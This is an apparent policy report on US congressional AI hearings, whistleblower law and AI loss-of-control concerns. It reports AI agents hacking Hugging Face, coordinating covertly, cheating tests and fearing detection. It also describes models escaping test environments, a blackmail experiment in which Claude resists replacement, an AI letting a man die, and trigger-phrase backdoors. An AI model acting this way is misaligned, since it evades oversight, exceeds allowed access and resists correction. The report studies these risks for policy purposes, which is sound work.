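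Two of Saunders's undated warnings came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had hacked Hugging Face. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the agents had set up their own message board to coordinate while they looked for security holes in other companies and for ways to cheat on performance tests. They also "displayed a concern about being caught". In 2024, Saunders had said that developers would need new methods for systems that could manipulate their supervisors or "hide misbehavior until deployed". The letter is a critic's summary of the company's disclosures and of outside audits, so its language is strong, but the episode is close enough to his warning that it should count in his favour.

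### What the senators asked

Seven senators asked questions, a count that also appears in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended. Democrats Dick Durbin, Amy Klobuchar and Alex Padilla and Republicans John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn joined Blumenthal and Hawley in the questioning. The senators came and went because of a floor vote and other hearings, and most used their five minutes on their own legislative interests.

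Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked whether the government could regulate an industry without experts as good as the industry's own. Mitchell thought it could hire them, although technology companies were offering pay packages of a million dollars. Toner said that slow hiring and outdated computers, as well as pay, made recruiting hard. Kennedy asked what a licence would achieve and why existing liability law was not enough. Toner replied that it was unclear who should be responsible when one company builds a model and another puts it to use, and that liability for faulty software was a discouraging precedent.

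Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and about election deepfakes, and complained that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding up two of her bills. Padilla asked how Congress should judge the US AI Safety Institute's new testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner said most of the testing would happen in private, so Congress would have to keep asking the institute whether it had the access, staff and money it needed.

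Blackburn began with privacy and Meta's use of public posts to train AI, then asked about the difference between systems that think and systems that act. Toner said that AI agents were still fairly basic but that, as far as she knew, all the top companies were working on them. This exchange, which lasted only a few minutes, was the closest the hearing came to the incidents of 2026.

Saunders, the only recent employee of a frontier AI company on the panel, got no questions in the first round. In Hendrix's transcript, Blumenthal asked every question Saunders answered, mostly after the other senators had finished. Hawley spent his whole turn on Toner, whose dispute with Altman was better known. To use a technical witness well, a chair could agree with members beforehand on who will question that witness and about what.

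### Remedies, and where the witnesses disagreed

Toner proposed six measures that she thought would help whether or not AGI came soon. She wanted Congress to require transparency from developers of high-stakes AI, fund research on measuring AI and making it safe, support independent auditing, protect whistleblowers, bring more technical experts into government, and clarify who is liable for harm. She also wanted the government to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced.

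The other witnesses supported much of this and added their own priorities. Saunders wanted outsiders to test models before and after release and to share the results, with extra requirements once a model reached a dangerous level of capability. He also wanted employees with concerns to have a clear government contact, because the exit agreement at his former company had discouraged him from voicing any. Harris wanted licensing, liability and hard-to-remove markers in AI-generated content. Mitchell suggested that laws should specify what companies must show and let them choose the method. A law that restricted methods, such as by forbidding developers to infer people's gender, could stop them from checking whether a model discriminates by gender.

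Mitchell and Harris worried more about harm AI was already doing, and Saunders more about future systems that nobody could control. Toner tried to cover both. Mitchell wrote that the two camps needed largely the same solutions. Harris had reached a similar view at conferences hosted by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, where he found that people trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity wanted almost the same policies as he did.

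They were right about audits, transparency, liability and whistleblower protection, but labels on AI-generated content would do almost nothing to prevent loss of control. Mitchell's main remedy depends on a disputed idea about how AI goes wrong. She argued that even an extreme harm, such as an AI system activating weapons while lying about it, is most likely when the training data contains something similar, so developers should study and select the data. Saunders feared systems that would find *novel* ways to manipulate their supervisors, and nobody can screen the data for a trick that is not in it. The Hugging Face incident does not resolve this dispute, because a model could have learned from the many hacking guides and message boards on the internet.

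Mitchell also doubted the goal of building AGI. She told Blumenthal that she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and she wanted developers to build models for specific tasks. Her view implied that companies should not have been trying to build AGI at all, whereas Saunders thought that people could work out how to make it safe if they prepared in time.

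The witnesses disagreed most sharply about open models, which anyone can download and run. Harris said that Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on thousands of images of child sexual abuse, even though another company involved had removed its copy. Mitchell said she had not known this and wanted to follow up. She favoured degrees of openness, where people might have to identify themselves or complete training before downloading a risky model. Harris replied that a company can never recall a model after releasing it, and he urged the senators not to exempt open models from AI laws.

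Neither side singled out the danger of chatbots harming children. A year later, several parents came before Congress for a hearing, chaired by Hawley, on chatbots that had allegedly harmed their children (Office of Senator Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025).

### The companies' replies and the missing side

No AI company had a representative on the panel. The closest OpenAI came to a reply was the day before, when it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter. On the day of the hearing, Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman would no longer be a member and that the committee would be able to delay launches. In a February 2025 update on its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that the committee could hold back a major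 release until it was satisfied about safety.

This was a relevant answer to the complaint about launch dates, provided the committee is willing to delay a launch. It did not address Saunders's claim about access controls, and OpenAI does not seem to have done so publicly since.

The senators arguably heard only one side. Hawley praised the witnesses for lacking the financial interest of the executives who had testified earlier. That was probably true, though nobody asked Saunders whether he still held shares in OpenAI. The witnesses also had other stakes in the subject. Toner had lost a boardroom fight with Altman, Harris had two bills awaiting the California governor's signature, and Mitchell worked for a company that rules on open models would affect.

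The companies had already testified at earlier hearings. Altman and an IBM executive appeared at the subcommittee's first AI hearing in May 2023. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, records that in September 2023 it heard from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, William Dally. Over the whole series, the senators heard from both executives and critics. The critics were not uniformly hostile. Toner would not call Altman's testimony false, and Harris volunteered that TikTok had been hiring safety staff while its rivals cut theirs.

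This answer works better for the general debate than for particular accusations. Altman could not have responded in 2023 to claims that Saunders first made to the subcommittee in 2024. The panel was also one-sided about remedies. When Kennedy questioned the point of licensing, only Harris, who supported it, answered him, and nobody on the panel argued against it. The chairs could have invited one informed opponent of their framework. They could also have sent OpenAI the passage about stolen models, asked for a written reply within a few weeks, and printed the reply alongside Saunders's testimony.

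## Protecting employees who speak to Congress

At the September 2024 hearing, Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all asked Congress to better protect whistleblowers. Mitchell told Blumenthal that she had to teach herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaking a confidentiality agreement, according to a transcript of their exchange in Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024).

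Eight months later, Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the first federal bill written for insiders at AI companies. Congress does not seem to have passed it by December 2026. An employee who wants to warn Congress about a dangerous model therefore has to rely on laws written for other purposes and on the law of the state they work in.

### What existing law covers

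The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives the example of nuclear energy in 1978. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions (Bullock and Arnold 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*), but no federal law gives AI engineers the same right.

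The existing law that comes closest to protecting AI company employees who speak to Congress is probably the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, including to a member of Congress. The Labor Department read it narrowly at first. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) cites a complaint by two senators that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary.

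OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies during most of the events discussed in these hearings, but by September 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Once a company's shares are listed, employees who report that it misled investors about safety can claim protection under a federal law, but there is still no such law for employees who report only that a model is dangerous.

Most of what worries insiders is legal, so a potential whistleblower has to guess whether a concern is financial enough for the SEC, as Toner told the senators. Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with an imaginary company whose own tests show that users can trick its new model into carrying out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that this company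 has broken the law, and they doubt that an employee fired for telling a government agency in confidence could do anything about it.

### What a confidentiality agreement can forbid

A company can lawfully forbid its staff to give trade secrets to competitors or journalists, and can sue those who do. It has less power over reports to the government. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding anyone who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC. A company can break the rule by imposing a restrictive agreement, even if it silences no one. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

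The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people from liability under trade-secret law when they tell a government official a secret in confidence, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This doesn't cover an employee who shows a Senate office alarming test results without suspecting a violation. The company could sue that employee for breach of contract. A court might well refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds, but few people want to risk the expense of a lawsuit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in March 2026 that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know that they are.

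A committee can reduce this risk by issuing a subpoena to a witness who is willing to talk. A private contract is generally no excuse for defying a subpoena, so the witness can tell a former employer that the testimony was required. A subpoena offers little protection to someone who still works at the company and fears losing their job.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It counts almost anyone who pays them for work as an employer, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI as well as to OpenAI.

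An employee would be protected when reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI. The protection would also cover reports of a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a clause that covers lawful conduct. Finally, an employee could report a security lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. Saunders's account of the holes in OpenAI's access controls would easily fit this last clause, with no need to show that the company had broken a law. In every case a reasonable belief is enough, so an employee who turns out to be wrong keeps the protection.

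The bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", and people inside the company with authority to supervise the employee or deal with the problem. It separately protects anyone who testifies in or assists a congressional investigation. It does not cover reports to journalists or the public.

An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report, even after they leave. The employee would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. They would only have to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal fees.

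The bill allows up to six years for some lawsuits, but an employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The complaint procedure comes from an aviation law that gives employees 90 days to file, so an employee who waited six months might have lost the right to sue.

Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first. If the bill had been law in 2024, OpenAI could still have written its exit agreements, but it could not have used them against a former employee who took a protected concern to Congress.

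### Status and criticism

The bill has seven Senate sponsors from both parties. BillTrack50 lists no action after 15 May 2025, when Grassley introduced the bill and it was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule the markup himself. Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the health committee, is not a sponsor. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House.

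In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). There is no public sign that Congress has adopted the amendment since. The standalone bill will expire at the end of this Congress unless it becomes law first.

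In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and little industry opposition. They also warned that passing any federal bill is hard. This one seems to have lacked a committee chair or party leader willing to spend time on it.

Most of the published criticism comes from supporters who think the bill is too narrow. Gitau and colleagues, who work on AI risk and whistleblowing, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The law for federal employees protects a report of the danger itself. Under Grassley's wording, an employer could argue that almost any response was appropriate, and courts might need years to settle what "appropriately" means. Gitau and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that the employee would have to establish both the danger and the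 inadequate response, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief. Still, an employee who reports a danger on the day they discover it, before the company has had time to respond, could lose protection, a problem Congress could solve by deleting the four-word phrase.

The bill also leaves out some of the people best placed to notice problems. Independent organisations often test models before release under unpaid agreements with the developer. If one of their researchers found that the developer had reported its test results selectively, the developer could cut off the researcher's access, and the bill would offer no remedy because the developer was never the researcher's employer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

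The bill may not cover everything an employee stands to lose. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of that is equity. The bill doubles "back pay" but does not mention equity, and courts disagree about whether shares that an employee has not yet earned count as back pay. An engineer on a work visa who loses the job may also lose the right to stay in the country, and receiving double pay some years later would not restore that right.

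Proving the employer's motive would remain difficult too. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation, as California law already does, when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. This would help in such cases, but it would also make it harder to dismiss someone for a good reason soon after they complained.

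The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, also has a title protecting whistleblowers. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called that title the best-thought-out part of the draft. The FRONTIER Act, a later bill, seems to have left it out.

### State law

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of law. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees who report some dangers that break no law, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the harm must also arise from a single incident. The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a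 problem in another team's work may not qualify.

SB 53 is stronger than Grassley's bill in one respect. It forbids developers from adopting a contract or policy that prevents these employees from making protected reports, so a company breaks the law by adopting one, even if it never enforces it. Gitau and colleagues recommend the same kind of ban for the federal bill, modelled on the SEC's rule.

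New York's labour law comes closest to what the whistleblower groups want. It protects private employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and the danger need not be catastrophic. The law also covers reports to employees of Congress, though the employee must usually try to tell the employer first.

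### An engineer who tells a Senate aide

Suppose an engineer believes her company released a model before finishing its safety tests, and she tells a senator's aide. Her protection depends on where she works and on what she can say beyond the fact that the tests were unfinished.

| Law | Does her concern qualify? | Does telling the aide qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Only if the company is publicly traded and she reasonably believes it defrauded shareholders | Probably |
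| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believes the release broke a law | Perhaps, if the Senate is conducting an inquiry |
| California's SB 53 | If she manages such risks and the danger is catastrophic, or the release broke SB 53 | Unclear, since the law refers to a "federal authority" |
| New York's labour law | If the release poses a substantial and specific danger | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | If the company failed to respond properly to such a danger | Probably, though it names only members and committees |

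In California, the best argument for an employee who reports skipped safety tests may be that the company broke its own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so skipping tests that the framework said would come before release could violate state law. The employee should read the framework before contacting anyone.

Grassley's bill would not automatically protect an employee who reports that her company released a model before it finished testing. Unfinished testing is a fault in the company's process, and she would need to connect it to a specific danger. Her report is weak if it says only that the release was early, but becomes much stronger if she can add that the cyberattack tests were only half done, that the early results were bad and that her manager knew. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not protect reports of highly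 speculative future harms.

Telling an aide rather than the senator is a smaller problem, because a court would probably treat a senator's staff as acting for the senator. The aide can largely fix it by asking the engineer to address a short written report to the senator or the committee and keep proof of the date. The aide should also ask her to speak to a lawyer before handing over documents, because the bill protects a "lawful act" but does not settle which internal files an employee may copy. She could instead describe the testing schedule and name the people who approved the release, which would let a committee request the records from the company.

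### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and descriptions of security holes, which may help a thief. Bullock and Arnold also point out that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor without being punished. They think Grassley's bill avoids this by protecting only reports made to the government or inside the company.

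Members of Congress may share an employee's report outside Congress, however. Grassley's own office gave the Associated Press a whistleblower letter about OpenAI in 2024, and the bill does not limit what a member may do with a report. The companies could reasonably ask for rules on this. One precedent is California's *SB 53*, which exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law. Congress could also require sensitive reports to be stored securely, and it could exclude disclosures of model weights from the protection, since a committee rarely needs them.

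This argument justifies restrictions on disclosing technical secrets but not on criticism. OpenAI's exit agreements applied even to criticism based on public facts, which reveals no trade secrets. It is also unclear why a company would need to hide from a Senate committee that it had cut a test short. The public interest in such a report is strong, and the commercial harm from a confidential one seems small. The companies have not strongly opposed the principle of protecting whistleblowers either. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

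### Haugen, Wynn-Williams and the Meta researchers

Congress had already heard from other technology whistleblowers, several of them from Facebook, now Meta. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left, including company research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. She gave documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal, and testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in October 2021. Because Facebook was publicly traded, her lawyers could argue that its conduct misled investors and bring her under the whistleblower protections in securities law. Kokotajlo and others who left OpenAI in 2024 did not have as clear a claim to those protections.

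Haugen's documents gave the senators evidence they could present at the hearing and quote for years. Four months after the hearing, Blumenthal and Blackburn, who led the subcommittee, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to children. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

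Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley in April 2025. She brought internal documents about the company's attempts to enter China and accused it of working with the Chinese government on censorship. Meta denied her account. It had already persuaded an arbitrator to order her to stop promoting her memoir and disparaging the company, under the terms of her severance agreement. Hawley said she faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the agreement. Her case shows that a severance agreement can expose a witness to large financial penalties even when a senator supports her.

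Grassley introduced his bill five weeks later, with Hawley as a sponsor. Wynn-Williams's testimony was probably not the main reason for it, since Bullock and Arnold trace the demand for the bill mainly to OpenAI's exit agreements, and much of what she alleged had nothing to do with AI. Her testimony does not seem to have led to any other federal law.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Judiciary subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents, including some about lawyers' involvement in the research. Meta denied suppressing research and pointed to the many studies it had approved. The hearing does not seem to have led to a federal law.

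### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

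Democrats in Congress led the calls for new rules, but some Republicans joined them, including members who seldom took a strong position on AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker to convene a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the House China committee, said Congress could not ignore "the realities of AI". Coxon also gave television interviews, and New York's city council invited him to testify the following month, according to The Straits Times's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

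Grassley's bill would not have protected the posts, because Coxon addressed them to the public. Gitau and colleagues had proposed an exception for employees who reasonably believe that a danger is imminent and serious, or that using official channels would be futile. Coxon might have qualified, but so might many people whose fears are mistaken. A company would struggle to undo the damage from a false alarm seen by 100 million people.

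Unlike Haugen's files, the posts made a broad accusation about the companies' motives and a forecast, neither of which a committee can easily check. Timing probably contributed a lot to their influence, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The resignation's effect on legislation is easy to exaggerate. Ted Cruz, the Commerce chair, responded by promoting a bill on catastrophic AI risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

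## Loss of control raised at a House hearing on China, June 2025

More than a year before Coxon resigned, members of the House Select Committee on China, which studies competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party, raised similar fears at a hearing on a different topic. The committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) announced a session on how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI.

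The chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, kept to the subject of China in his opening statement on 25 June 2025. He described a new Cold War and called for airtight controls on exports of American technology, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the ranking Democrat, spoke next. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control.

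### The three witnesses

Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, treated AI as the latest area of a long rivalry. He called China a fast follower that relies on other people's inventions. He thought the United States could lose by letting its fears slow it down or by letting China keep stealing its work.

Mark Beall handled government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He told the committee that America was in one race for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted it to win, and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and to consider narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

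Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and ran its policy work, testified that America could win the race to build powerful AI but also had to get safety right. Members put most of their questions to him. Like any executive, he had a business to protect, and he recommended, among other things, that the government use more AI.

### The blackmail test

The most concrete evidence about loss of control came from Anthropic's research. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company made its newest model, Claude Opus 4, an assistant at a fictional firm. The model could read emails implying that the firm would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the switch was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive by threatening to reveal the affair. Clark wrote that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly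 in tests, though nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

Krishnamoorthi asked about a harsher experiment that Anthropic had published the week before. In the experiment, an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it, and it let him die when it had the chance. Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models into extreme situations and publishes research on what they do. "So the answer is yes", said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. Krishnamoorthi spent most of his five minutes on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, and he did not ask how often the model had let Kyle die or what Anthropic had changed afterwards.

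Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, returned to the blackmail test. He found it disturbing that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because AI companies do this kind of research, publish it and increasingly work on it with the government. He said the greater danger was the same behaviour in Chinese models, which Americans would not hear about.

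Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said that Anthropic had shown something close to this. A developer can train a model to seem harmless until a particular word or phrase triggers different behaviour. One of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for this. "I am not sure I feel a lot better", Dunn replied.

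Dunn was right. Publishing research tells people that a model sometimes attempts blackmail but does not stop it from doing so, and the companies could stop publishing whenever they liked. Clark could have said that the models of mid-2025 were too weak to do much damage this way, which would have been a better reason for calm. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, went further and accused Anthropic of knowing that matters were worse and hiding it. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Clark raising the blackmail test himself in his opening statement.

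### Johnson, Moran and Tokuda

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He concluded that America had to win, and asked whether safety work would slow it down. Clark compared AI to cars, saying that airbags and seat belts had made more people willing to buy one, and that Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off between safety and success. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then put the question to Mahnken, who answered "Absolutely". Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* led with this dispute.

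Clark's comparison works for faults that customers notice. A business will pay extra for a model that does not make things up. It has much less reason to pay for months of testing whether a future model would resist being replaced, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Clark came close to conceding this later in the hearing, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory outside checks. Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought it was too early to decide, and hoped for agreed national security tests within a year.

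Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later spoke up after Coxon's resignation, asked about AI systems that could soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. Clark said nobody would want a system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Moran also asked which line Congress must not let China cross. Beall replied that people grow AI systems more than they build them, and that the danger starts once a system can build its successors.

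Moran had asked about China, but Beall's red line applies to any country, and American companies were much closer to crossing it. Anthropic had tested how much several models could speed up the training of another AI model. According to Clark's written testimony, DeepSeek's latest model achieved a median gain of 8.5%, while Claude Opus 4 reached 200% and an experienced human engineer 400%. Moran said he agreed with Beall, then repeated that America had to win the race.

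With her time almost gone, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced AI systems, and whether that could have consequences everywhere even if America's systems were in order. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. Her colleagues had mostly treated dangerous AI as something China would build or use. There was no time for an answer, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

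### The argument for winning and getting safety right

Clark called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient". The argument for this claim has several premises, some much better supported than others.

Clark expected "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2025, that meant Congress had about 18 months to prepare. The forecast period has now begun, but his comparison is too loose to say exactly what would count as powerful AI.

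Clark then argued that it matters who develops powerful AI first, because AI reflects the society that builds it. He had some evidence from a test in which Anthropic set DeepSeek's R1 model to work as an online content moderator with very few instructions. The model followed the Chinese government's known restrictions and was also harsher on posts that criticised human rights abuses in other countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

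The next premise is that America can win the competition with China. Clark thought it depended mainly on computing power, so the United States could keep its lead by denying China advanced chips. Anthropic judged that both versions of R1, when released, were about six months behind the best American models.

Clark argued that winning would not be enough, because powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it. People can misuse it, and it can do things its makers never intended, as in the blackmail test. He added that Americans could manage these dangers at home but not in China. He therefore concluded that America should build powerful AI first, and that the government should pay for the testing needed to make it safe.

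The claim about managing the dangers at home is the weakest part of the argument. Clark's evidence for it concerns misuse. The updated R1 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The difference is large, though the American models still answered about half the questions. Clark reported no such advantage on unintended behaviour, the risk that could lead to loss of control, and said that every major lab's models had the problem.

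The premises are also in tension. Clark wanted a democracy to build powerful AI first because he believed its values would carry over into the technology. But those values would matter little if the builder could not control the system, so his case for a democracy getting there first depends on solving the control problem in time.

### Whether racing makes AI less safe

The strongest statement of the main objection to racing was in Beall's (2025) written testimony, where he said that a treaty might be necessary and called the superintelligence race one that "cannot be won – only survived". When he spoke at the hearing, he left out that description and changed "existential crisis" to "a crisis".

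A race makes safety harder because tests take time. In 2024, Saunders and Toner had described how companies set a launch date and then fitted the testing around it. A country that thinks second place would be ruinous has even more reason to skip tests. A six-month lead doesn't leave time for many checks if one search for hidden behaviour takes a month. And if China is a fast follower, as Mahnken said, faster American development will speed up China's too. As thezvi pointed out, it makes little sense to respond to every Chinese advance by going faster when China will copy the results.

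Mahnken replied that losing would be worse. He worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. If so, American restraint might hand the lead to a government that takes fewer precautions. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, added that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for the rest of the world.

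This is a strong reply for ordinary military and commercial AI, which people can expect to control. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because a country that cannot control what it builds gains nothing by building it first. Mahnken's view of China was also only a suspicion, and no member asked him for evidence. This matters because if Chinese leaders fear losing control of their own systems, they have a reason to bargain, and the talks Beall wanted could succeed. Tokuda's question about China's own systems might have drawn out what the witnesses knew.

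Beall also offered a way to combine the two positions. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that America's speed relative to China's mattered more than its absolute speed. On this view, America could slow China down with chip controls and use some of its lead to work on safety. That seems right, but it works only if the companies use the time that way. Nobody asked Clark how many months of its lead Anthropic would give up to finish testing a model. Senators had much the same dispute in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

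### How many members raised the subject

The House Select Committee on the CCP recorded 16 members as present, of whom 14 spoke. Sorting them by what they said gives this count:

| What the member raised | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as a danger, AI misbehaviour or loss of control | Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda, Moran | 4 |
| Other safety questions, such as speed, testing and weapons | Johnson, Moulton, Khanna | 3 |
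| Superintelligence, but only as a prize | Torres | 1 |
| Other subjects only | Moolenaar, Carson, LaHood, Hinson, Brown, Nunn | 6 |

The six members in the last row asked about more than chips and exports. LaHood asked whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about jobs. Torres spent his time on chips, energy and export controls.

The four members who raised loss of control, two Republicans and two Democrats, spent much of their time on other subjects. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, meanwhile asked Clark about possible conflicts of interest, mentioning that senior people at Anthropic had worked for the Biden administration and for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Clark answered that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". He evidently thought safety was easier to defend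 at the hearing as part of winning.

Some commentators were much more excited. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quoted, called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said lawmakers showed an awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. It singled out the seven members in the first two rows of the table, so on a generous reading half the speakers were concerned about safety. The forum post *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025) argued that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal and now needed to hear what America should do about it.

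Transformer also acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. Washington had seemed to start taking the issue seriously once before, in the spring of 2023, and in the week of the hearing Congress looked ready to block state AI laws for ten years, a plan it soon dropped. thezvi, who reviewed the session member by member, was sceptical, calling it "a start" but finding that most of the talk was about beating China.

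The transcript fits the sceptical reading better. Politicians had become more willing to talk about the risk, since mainly witnesses warned of the dangers of AGI at the Senate hearing of September 2024, whereas members of both parties raised loss of control unprompted in June 2025. But only four of the 14 members did so, which is too few to call the hearing a turning point.

### Whether the concern lasted

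Moolenaar approved Tokuda's request for written answers, but Clark's published replies include no answer to Tokuda. On 10 September 2025, Clark answered two questions from Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and five from Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who had not attended the hearing (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). The questions covered military norms, DeepSeek, government testing, export controls, open models and procurement, and none was about losing control of AI.

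Clark came closest to the subject in his reply to Moulton, when he recommended keeping a person involved in high-risk decisions and giving permanent legal status to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US AI Safety Institute. Stevens had written that American models "consistently refuse" dangerous questions about biological weapons. Clark repeated the figures showing that Claude refused only about half of them, but did not point out her mistake.

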